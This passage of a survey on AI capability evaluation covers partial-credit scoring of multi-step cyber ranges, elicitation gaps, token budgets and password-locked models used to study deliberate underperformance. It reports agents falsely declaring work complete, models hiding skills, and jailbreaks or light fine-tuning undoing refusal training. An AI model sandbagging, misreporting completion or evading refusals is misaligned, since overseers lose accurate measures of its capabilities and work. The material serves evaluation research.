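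Repeated sampling can make luck look like ability. The researchers removed films with common words for titles, such as "It", because a model could name them by accident. They also excluded multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time and hides a small improvement. The method works best when correct answers are almost impossible to guess and easy to check.

### Partial credit for long tasks

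Evaluators can rarely run thousands of attempts at a task that takes an agent hours, but they can learn more from each attempt by dividing the task into milestones and counting how many the agent reaches. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) does this for hacking exercises, giving credit for steps such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining control of an account. An agent often reaches several milestones without completing the exercise, and a pass/fail score would not show this progress.

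The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used the same approach in "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None of them finished the attack, so a pass/fail score would have given all seven a zero. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, AISI reports.

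In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5 (CAISI, 2026). The network has no active defenders, as AISI notes, so these counts do not measure how far the models would get against a well-protected company.

Step counts are especially useful when there are few attempts, because every run contributes one, whether or not the model finishes. A model that finishes one run in ten on average has a 35% chance of finishing none in a ten-run test. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in AISI's later testing, up from 3, but luck alone could account for the difference.

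Several tests of office and software work introduced partial credit in 2026. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the example of two agents, one of which completes eight of ten subtasks and the other only one. Both get zero under pass/fail scoring. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gives each subtask *i* a score *r*(*i*) between 0 and 1 and a weight *w*(*i*), and calculates

*R* = Σ *w*(*i*)*r*(*i*) / Σ *w*(*i*).

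*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on everyday computer work, has an average of 27 checkpoints per task. It checks the final state of the computer, so an agent gets credit whatever order it worked in. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) calculates progress after every action, so it can identify an agent that finished the task and then undid the work. A check of the final state alone would record that agent as a failure.

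A high partial score can also overstate how close an agent is to finishing a task. If one step is much harder than the rest, an agent may complete all the others and still be far from finishing, so the score depends heavily on how the designers divide and weight the task. A partial score can also understate an agent's skills when steps have to be done in order. An agent stuck at step 5 of "The Last Ones" gets no credit for skills it would have used at step 20. An evaluator can test those skills by having an expert complete the step that blocks the agent or by starting a run from a later point, in either case recording how much help the agent needed.

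Scoring by milestones also requires deciding whether the agent reached each one. Programs can check a file or a password, but in OSWorld 2.0 language models determine about 12% of the total score by judging questions such as whether an email suits its context. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) warns that judgments of an agent's individual steps can depend on how the labels are defined and on the judge's biases. The paper's own judge can abstain on an item when the record of the run lacks enough evidence.

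### Facts, calculations and chains of actions

Scoring delays the detection of some capabilities longer than others, depending largely on their form. A single fact usually takes only a few tokens to state, so errors have little room to compound. In Du's experiment, accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose smoothly from the start as the loss fell. An evaluator who asks about a particular fact is likely to notice soon after the model learns it, so the greater risk is that no question covers the fact.

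Scores on short calculations can stay flat for longer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Du's models made no visible progress until their loss fell to about 2.2. That test used exact matching, so some of the delay may come from the scoring, as it did in Schaeffer's arithmetic experiments. The answers are short and a program can check them, so an evaluator can feasibly run the 3,000 attempts needed to detect a success rate of one in 1,000.

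On tasks that require many steps, complete successes come late and each attempt is expensive. Suppose an agent attempts a 32-step attack and stops at its first error. At 80% accuracy per step, it completes four steps on average and finishes fewer than one run in 1,000. At 90%, it completes nearly nine steps on average and finishes about 3% of runs. Even at 90%, a test of ten runs would include no complete success about 70% of the time, although the average number of steps completed had more than doubled.

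## What better prompts, tools and further training uncover

Elicitation changes a model's answers rather than how they are scored. An evaluator who does little of it leaves an elicitation gap, which is the difference between the model's test score and the best score it could reach. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gathered published evidence on how large that gap can be. They looked at techniques that improve a model after its initial training and, where possible, compared a small model using the technique with a much larger model without it.

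### From solved examples to choosing among answers

The simplest technique is to put a few solved examples in the prompt. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights that saw examples beat the 175-billion-weight version that saw none. On two other tests, the examples helped only about as much as doubling the model's size.

Letting a model reason before it answers raised text-davinci-002's score from 17.7% to 78.7% in Kojima and colleagues' experiment, and it had a comparable effect on Google's PaLM. When the prompt contained examples with the reasoning written out, the PaLM version with 62 billion weights did better on two sets of mathematical word problems than the 540-billion-weight version did without that reasoning in its prompt. Each answer took up to ten times as much text.

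Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, learned through fine-tuning to call a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the compute used in its original training. Toolformer then beat the largest GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, but its translations did not improve significantly, even with the translator.

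A calculator does the arithmetic itself, so like the French-English dictionary, it supplies a skill rather than drawing out one the model already has. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore treat gains from tools and scaffolds as a separate matter that fine-tuning a bare model does not help estimate. Safety tests still have to include these gains, because attackers can also use tools such as calculators and browsers.

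LATS, a scaffold from 2023, lets a model try several actions, run the resulting code, reflect on what went wrong and continue from the most promising attempt. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher on the HumanEval programming problems than GPT-4 with a simple prompt, using roughly 80 times the computation per problem. Other tasks are impossible without a scaffold. Also in 2023, researchers connected GPT-4 to the web, equipment manuals and a laboratory robot, and the system synthesised several chemicals. A language model alone can only describe such work, so any model, however capable, would fail a test that left out the scaffold.

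When a model generates many answers but can submit only one, a verifier can choose among them. The verifier is a copy of the model that researchers have fine-tuned to judge whether a proposed solution is correct. On school mathematics problems, a 6-billion-weight model whose verifier chose among 100 candidate solutions outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-weight model. In programming, where a few test cases filter out most wrong programs, the 300-million-weight version of AlphaCode beat the 9-billion-weight version when the smaller one generated a million candidates per problem and the larger one generated 1,000.

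### Learned prompts and fine-tuning

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers before processing it. Unlike the prompts above, which consist of words, a soft prompt is a set of such lists that need not correspond to any word. The evaluator adjusts the numbers with the same procedure used to train models, but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes using the number of learned tokens as a measure of how far a model is from a behaviour. If *L*(*n*) is the model's loss on a task with a trained soft prompt of *n* tokens, and *T* is the loss that counts as success, the distance is

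*C* = min { *n* : *L*(*n*) ≤ *T* }.

Nordby trained soft prompts for small Pythia models. It was easy to get the 70-million-weight model to repeat a one-token word indefinitely. Its loss was 19.1 without a soft prompt, 1.81 with one learned token and 0.0004 with four. Chess was much harder. The same model's loss on recorded games kept falling until the prompt had about 512 learned tokens, and even the best-scoring model in the experiment struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the models had no significant hidden chess skill, only mechanisms that helped with surface features such as the format of a move.

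A short soft prompt that works is good evidence that the model already had the skill, since so few tokens can add little new information. With hundreds of learned tokens, some of the improvement may come from what the prompt has learned about the task. Failure is harder to interpret. Nordby lacked the computing power to train most of the prompts to completion, and on a path-finding task 64 tokens sometimes did worse than 16. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and these results come from models thousands of times smaller than current ones.

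Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Davidson and colleagues found that it typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so fine-tuning it would cost less than $500,000 at the first share and less than $5,000 at the second. In one of their cases, a model wrote its own programming puzzles and solutions, a program discarded the solutions that failed, and the model trained on the rest. After this training, the smallest model outperformed an untuned model 22 times its size.

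Heavier fine-tuning reveals less about what the original model could already do. A PaLM model with 8 billion weights beat the 540-billion-weight version on competition mathematics after training on 118 gigabytes of cleaned scientific papers, enough text to teach it a lot of mathematics.

### Testing models that refuse

Developers train the models they release to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious scores zero on the test, even if it could have answered correctly. That score is misleading if someone can get around the refusal.

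Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which refusal training, and even training meant to erase dangerous knowledge, often only hid capabilities. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals, could still bring them out. Fine-tuning on very few examples also undid refusal training in several experiments. Without changing any weights, Nordby used a 64-token soft prompt to remove about two thirds of the difference in loss between TinyLlama, a small chat model, and its base model. The prompted model still behaved like an assistant in conversations, but it was far more willing to go along with questionable requests.

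An outside evaluator who gets only the public version of a model may mistake a refusal for inability, and the mistake can last until someone publishes a working jailbreak. The evaluator can search for jailbreaks, but new ones keep appearing. A more reliable method is for the developer to supply a version that follows instructions and never went through refusal training, often called a helpful-only model.

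### Converting the gain into compute and time

Five points on a mathematics test and five points on a programming test are not the same amount of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore express every improvement in training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores *p*, and scores *p*\* once it has the enhancement. Let *C*′ be the compute needed to train a model that scores *p*\* without it. The compute-equivalent gain is

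*G* = *C*′ / *C*.

Both models should use their compute as well as possible. Most enhancements in the survey had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20.

If the compute used for the largest training runs grows by a factor *g* each year, the gain can be converted into time. An evaluator who leaves out the enhancement will not see the score *p*\* until somebody trains a plain model with *G* times the compute, which takes

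*T* = ln(*G*) / ln(*g*) years.

In September 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a gain of 5 equals one year of growth and a gain of 20 about 1.9 years. In the notation used for the measured lag, *T* is an estimate of *t*(test) − *t*(known) across successive models rather than within one training run.

| Enhancement and test | Gain in training compute | Computation per answer | Years at fivefold growth |
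|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning aloud, mathematical word problems | About 9 | Up to 10 times | 1.4 |
| LATS scaffold, programming | Over 10 | About 80 times | Over 1.4 |
| Fine-tuning to use a browser, long factual answers | About 13 | Unchanged | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuning to use several tools, facts and arithmetic | Over 20 | Unchanged | Over 1.9 |
| Solved examples in the prompt, SuperGLUE | Over 26 | 5 to 50 times | Over 2.0 |
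| Verifier choosing among 100 answers, school mathematics | Over 26 | 200 times | Over 2.0 |

Some estimates depend on an assumption about how scores rise with compute. For example, researchers improved a verifier by having people check each step of a solution instead of only its final answer, and the score rose by eight percentage points. Training a model with about 200 times the compute had raised the score by 20 points. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the eight-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute. That is 1.3 years of growth in training compute, on top of the gain from the older kind of verifier. Even an evaluator who used the best method of 2021 would have missed this additional gain.

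These conversions are rough, and several known errors make the resulting times too long. PaLM's largest version had too little training data for its size, so a better-trained one would have scored higher and reduced the estimated gain. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation for reasoning aloud with newer models, they got smaller gains. Researchers also tend to publish comparisons that favor their method. On some tests extra compute hardly raises scores, so even a small improvement from an enhancement converts to a very large gain. For one combination of fine-tuning and voting among answers in competition mathematics, the assumed curve gave a gain of 1.2 million, which converts to 8.7 years. Davidson and colleagues regard some of these estimates as implausibly high.

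Better training methods also shorten the time, because plain models then improve faster than their compute grows. If such methods added another factor of three a year, effective compute would grow fifteenfold a year, and gains of 5 and 20 would equal 0.6 and 1.1 years of growth.

Other errors make the times too short, because most of the gains are minimum estimates and people combine enhancements. On one test of truthfulness, combining browser use with selection among answers improved performance as much as increasing compute more than 220-fold would. Davidson and colleagues, however, expect the combined gain from several enhancements to be less than the product of their separate gains. The measure is meaningless for tasks that no unenhanced model of any size can do.

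The survey also left open whether gains change as models grow. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) reports a small controlled comparison of models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights, trained on the same text and then given the same reinforcement learning. The larger model scored higher throughout but gained no more from the reinforcement learning than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain much larger. A gain measured on one model may therefore not hold for another of the same size trained on different data.

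The baseline has also risen, because models that reason before answering by default already include much of that earlier gain. The remaining lag comes from enhancements that the evaluator leaves out or that nobody has found yet.

### Password-locked models

Elicitation methods are hard to test on naturally hidden capabilities, because nobody knows how well the model could do. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid a capability on purpose. They trained a strong model to keep giving strong answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden capability without the password, using the model's score with the password as the benchmark.

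They did this for four main tasks: 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 competition mathematics problems, 15,439 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and 3,726 critiques explaining what was wrong with code. The locked models had about 7 billion weights, and in programming and mathematics they imitated a Pythia model with 1 billion.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which is easy to memorise and gives the model little information about how it should behave, whereas a program or proof shows the intended quality in every line.

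Training on demonstrations from one category of mathematics problem, or one level of difficulty, also unlocked the other categories or levels. Demonstrations in one field could unlock a capability locked behind a different password, though on MMLU the results varied by subject. Demonstrations worked poorly when they came from a field that the locking had left out.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model for these tasks, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own hidden level, however many demonstrations they saw. On the code critiques, even good demonstrations did not bring the locked model up to its hidden level, probably because it could not imitate their style well. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned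 Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, since training a model to copy weaker demonstrators can hide how much better it is.

That situation becomes more likely as models overtake human experts, so the researchers also tried methods that require only a way to recognise good answers. In one of these, expert iteration, they had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best answers, and repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and critiques. It did much worse in mathematics, because a model imitating the 1-billion-weight Pythia almost never solved a problem and so had almost no correct answers to learn from. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing when the locked model's visible behaviour was to produce random tokens.

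The researchers had installed these locks by fine-tuning, which often makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. As a check, they trained very small models from scratch with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations, still a small number.

Eliciting hidden capabilities was probably easier in these experiments than it would be in real cases. The password alone determined whether the model used its skill, whereas a natural capability may depend on context in complicated ways. The researchers had also trained the strong model on each task before locking it, which may have made the hidden skill easier to elicit. The weak model had learned from the strong one's answers, so even its poor attempts gave useful guidance. Finally, a model that underperforms deliberately might resist retraining, which password-locked models do not.

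### A harder lock

Because password-locked models had proved easy to unlock, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) set a tougher test. It compared elicitation methods, including prompting, steering the model's internal state and fine-tuning, on ordinary password-locked models and on a new kind built with circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the internal states a model would use to produce an unwanted answer.

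On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability. An evaluator who used only prompts would have judged that model a poor programmer, however many times they repeated the test.

The methods therefore have no fixed order of strength. Fine-tuning needed hundreds of demonstrations on Greenblatt's multiple-choice questions, while good prompts were enough for Hofstätter's models on questions in the same format. Hofstätter and colleagues found that combining methods tended to help, and recommend fine-tuning wherever the evaluator can do it. This gives developers, who hold the weights, an advantage over outside evaluators who can only send prompts.

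### Does training reveal a skill or teach it?

The password-locked models were built to have their skills. When an ordinary model succeeds after further training, the training may have revealed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. The detection lag began during pretraining only in the first case, because in the second there was no skill to detect before the further training.

Since 2025, researchers have debated this mainly for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This method makes a model's successful attempts more likely, and it produced much of the recent improvement in mathematics and programming.

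Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models were clearly ahead with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

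In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The base model could also solve almost all the hard competition problems that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as currently practised, makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it fundamentally new ones. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, on a stronger model's written reasoning, stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts both had.

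If this is right, an evaluator who drew a few hundred answers per problem from the base model would have found most of the ability before reinforcement learning began, while one who drew a single answer would have found it only afterwards. Drawing many answers can then reveal some abilities that would otherwise show up only after further training, provided the evaluator can recognise a correct answer.

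### Lucky answers and short budgets

A base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) bases its reply to the sharpening view mainly on this point. It counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and by that measure reinforcement learning improves results at every number of attempts.

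To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems they solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on a school mathematics test and for five of six on the competition, though these samples are small. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests, so lucky answers are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

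Bansal and colleagues dispute the finding on other grounds. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved along the way. The checkpoint at 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, even with eight solved examples in its prompt. After reinforcement learning, which used no written solutions, it solved about 18%. The share solved within 32 attempts also rose, so the model could now solve more problems, at least within that many attempts. When the researchers fine-tuned a checkpoint on written solutions before applying reinforcement learning, the first-attempt score rose but the 32-attempt score fell, as in Yue's results. They conclude that the fine-tuning causes this narrowing.

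This is not conclusive. Yue's mathematics experiments also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, without fine-tuning on solutions first, and still found narrowing. Their curves often crossed only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so a test that stops at 32 could miss the crossing. Yue also started with finished models that had seen far more text and may have had more latent solutions than a small checkpoint early in its training.

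An evaluator could hardly have predicted from the early checkpoint's 2% that further training would raise it to 18%. The 18% comes from runs that succeeded. Some training runs on checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens produced no improvement, apparently because of the random numbers used, so one failed attempt at fine-tuning is weak evidence that a capability is out of reach.

### Problems the base model never solves

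If every attempt at a problem fails during reinforcement learning, the program gives them all the same score, and the model has nothing to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this is why the standard method has trouble extending a model's range, because the problems that most require new reasoning provide no signal. The same obstacle stopped Greenblatt's models from recovering their mathematical ability.

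Training may be able to overcome this obstacle. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites a study, ProRL, which argues that prolonged reinforcement learning made it possible to solve some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling. A curriculum that moves gradually from easier to harder problems is another way to obtain the first successes.

Invented tasks allow a cleaner test because researchers know exactly what the model has seen. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught a model individual functions, such as *f* and *g*, but withheld the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine them, and this ability carried over to new settings. Because the model already knew the individual functions and the training added the ability to combine them,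 neither "reveal" nor "teach" fully describes what happened.

Qu argues that the dispute has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on two properties of the base model: how often it produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step separately when the steps are arranged for it. A model that does both needs only amplification. A model that can carry out the steps but never combines them has to learn the combination, and a model that lacks some of the steps has to learn those as well.

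In Qu's experiments with three small language models, some checkpoints performed every step reliably but did not improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution during training. After a modest amount of supervised training on combinations of steps, the models occasionally produced complete solutions, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains. The capability could therefore look absent in ordinary tests, and even after a serious attempt at reinforcement learning, even though a little supervised training would have made it learnable.

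The disagreement is partly about what counts as a capability. Yue and colleagues count a model as able to solve a problem if any of several hundred attempts succeeds. By that definition, a base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts already has the capability, and reinforcement learning makes it reliable. If a model must instead succeed in half of its attempts, the same training creates the capability.

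To help tell whether further training taught a model a skill or uncovered one it already had, an evaluator can give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If the second model learns the skill equally fast, the training probably taught it to the first. If the second model learns nothing, the first probably had the skill already. Similarly, interventions on Park and colleagues' image generator failed at early checkpoints and worked at later ones. When anyone can download the weights, though, the risk is much the same whether the training taught the skill or uncovered it.

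## How the computing budget of a test changes its result

Even with good prompts and tools, a model can fail a test because the evaluator stops it too soon. Most tests of agents cap the tokens, the time or the number of turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result) for each task. An agent that reaches the cap fails the task, however close it was to the answer.

An agent processes many more tokens than it writes, because the model rereads the record of its earlier work before each action. Suppose each action adds 2,000 tokens to the record. After 50 actions the record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 2.5 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which tracks hacking ability, caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, so this agent would get about 50 actions.

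### A curve in place of a score

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, report performance at every budget up to a high cap. If *s*(*i*) is the best score that run *i* reaches and κ(*i*) is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score, the average score at budget *t* is

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *s*(*i*) · [κ(*i*) ≤ *t*],

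where *N* is the number of runs and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. On a pass/fail test, *S*(*t*) is the share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used *t* tokens. One set of long runs therefore gives the result for every smaller budget as well. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is only a minimum. The curve can never fall, because it keeps a model's best answer even if the model later replaces it with a worse one.

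In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* presented curves of this kind for private hacking tasks. AISI ran the study with Irregular, a company that sells security evaluations. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction, which shortens older parts of the record so that an agent can continue past what the model can read at once. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million, AISI would have recorded those tasks as too hard for every model it tested.

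In AISI's tests, models' success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI shows how this could affect a safety decision with the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points, and gaining another 5.4 would require a total budget of 100 million tokens. The study had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. It also could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, although newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold.

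### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues looked for the same effect outside hacking. They took six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic's Claude Opus line and three from OpenAI's GPT-5 line, and ran them on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. The benchmarks were TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations). They also included AISI's earlier results on 71 short hacking tasks and on the simulated network attack "The Last Ones".

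In the five main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. The software ended an attempt if the model kept submitting the same answer.

| Benchmark | Upper end of usual budget (tokens) | AISI's budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
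|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training. The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend on the token budget from which they are measured. The public TerminalBench limits each task to between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that these limits correspond to between about 1 million and 7.3 million tokens, and they measure the gain from 7.3 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens and reports that performance on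 the software benchmarks rose by about 25% by 10 million.

Readers of other evaluations often cannot make such a comparison. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues surveyed, 42 gave no token limit.

On HealthBench, all six models' scores stopped rising within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. But allowing more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks, including HealthBench, by 6.4 to 17.3 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, retries added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it was not. An attacker gets such feedback when an exploit works or fails, but someone asking for advice about an unfamiliar field usually does not. Even when it gave no feedback, the study counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right.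 A user who had to rely on the first or last answer would have seen lower scores on most of the benchmarks.

How an evaluator divides a budget also affects the score. McFadyen and colleagues calculated that splitting one long run into ten shorter ones with the same total budget would raise the chance of at least one success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the chance would rise only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models would do worse because each short run would end before the model had done enough work on the problem.

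Time limits have similar effects. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) ran agents on TerminalBench with up to 32 times the default time limit. At the default limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than with a generic one called Terminus-2. Most of that difference disappeared when the agents had more time. This suggests that a better scaffold helps partly by making agents faster, and an evaluator with a weaker scaffold can make up for that part by allowing more time.

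### Long tasks run out of budget first

A fixed token cap restricts long tasks more than short ones. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, across 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship was roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than the fitted exponent implies, so they are only rough guides.

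Individual tasks vary widely around this trend. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest link between human difficulty ratings and token use in coding. Of the tasks rated as taking people under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. An evaluator can use human working time to set a budget for a set of tasks, but not to predict how many tokens a single task will need.

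No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones", a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI had compared seven models on two simulated networks, using budgets of 10 million to 100 million tokens. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget.

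McFadyen and colleagues found that the average progress of a newer version of the same model levelled off within 100 million tokens, with many but not all of the steps completed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model in that comparison, also levelled off, probably because it could get no further. A flat curve can therefore mean that a model has nearly finished the task or that it is stuck, and the evaluator has to check the curve's height to tell which.

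### The measured speed of progress

The budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. In February 2026, using a cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI later compared two budgets for models released over the previous year and found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, an article on the news site The Decoder, gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at the higher budget and 67 to 91 days at the lower one. These figures are roughly consistent with AISI's, because a 60% steeper trend divides the doubling time by 1.6, which would reduce 67 to 91 days to 42 to 57.

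The difference arises because newer models gain more from extra computing. AISI puts the current best time horizon at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Suppose the best model a year earlier had managed 30 minutes at the lower budget and 1 hour at the higher one. The horizon would then have grown fourfold at the lower budget, doubling every six months, and fourteenfold at the higher budget, doubling about every three months.

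Lyptus Research also found that a larger token budget improved results. The Decoder reports that the time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex on hacking tasks, at a 50% success rate, rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

The steeper trend is less certain than the slower one. AISI keeps the 2.5-million cap for its regular estimates because, without it, models solve too much of the task suite for AISI to calculate a horizon. In May 2026 the longest task in that suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation.

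A low token cap makes results comparable over time, but it can distort comparisons between models. On tasks capped at 2.5 million tokens per attempt, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well as the strongest hacking models released four months earlier. The real gap is wider than four months if the closed models gain more from extra tokens, and narrower if GLM-5.2 does.

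### Why newer models gain more

Until late 2025, a larger computing budget rarely changed the results of hacking tests. Many models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes or planned poorly over long stretches, according to AISI, so extra tokens only prolonged runs that had already gone wrong.

McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations task by task on the five main benchmarks and the short hacking tasks. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it, which excludes single lucky successes. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks and solved those tasks more reliably on all but HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solution on only four.

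These results help explain why the gap between generations widens as the budget grows. Newer models used the extra tokens to solve tasks that older models had failed even at the highest budget. If newer models had only become faster, their lead would have been largest at small budgets, and older models would have caught up at larger ones. On the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the tasks that only newer models could solve were concentrated among the harder ones.

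### A threshold passed at one budget and missed at another

One recent model in AISI's tests had an 80% time horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. If a developer required stronger safeguards once a model could complete two-hour hacking tasks 80% of the time, this model would trigger the requirement only when tested with the larger budget.

If the horizon rises as a power of the budget between those two points, it reaches two hours at about 16 million tokens. A developer who quadrupled the budget to 10 million would measure about an hour and a half and still miss the capability.

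A developer who kept testing at 2.5 million tokens would first see a pass when a later model had three times the horizon at that budget. Tripling takes about 1.6 doublings, so at AISI's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the test would detect the capability seven and a half months late. At the faster recent rate of one doubling every 67 to 91 days, it would be three and a half to almost five months late. In the notation used earlier, this delay is *t*(test) − *t*(known), measured across successive models. The developer could have avoided it by raising the token budget, without a better prompt or further training.

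### When more computing does not help

A larger budget helps only if the agent uses it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents each worked on a research project for days and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the work again. The operators of another benchmark, PostTrainBench, had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. McFadyen and colleagues built a similar prompt into their software. An evaluator who raises the budget without such a prompt may see little change in the result.

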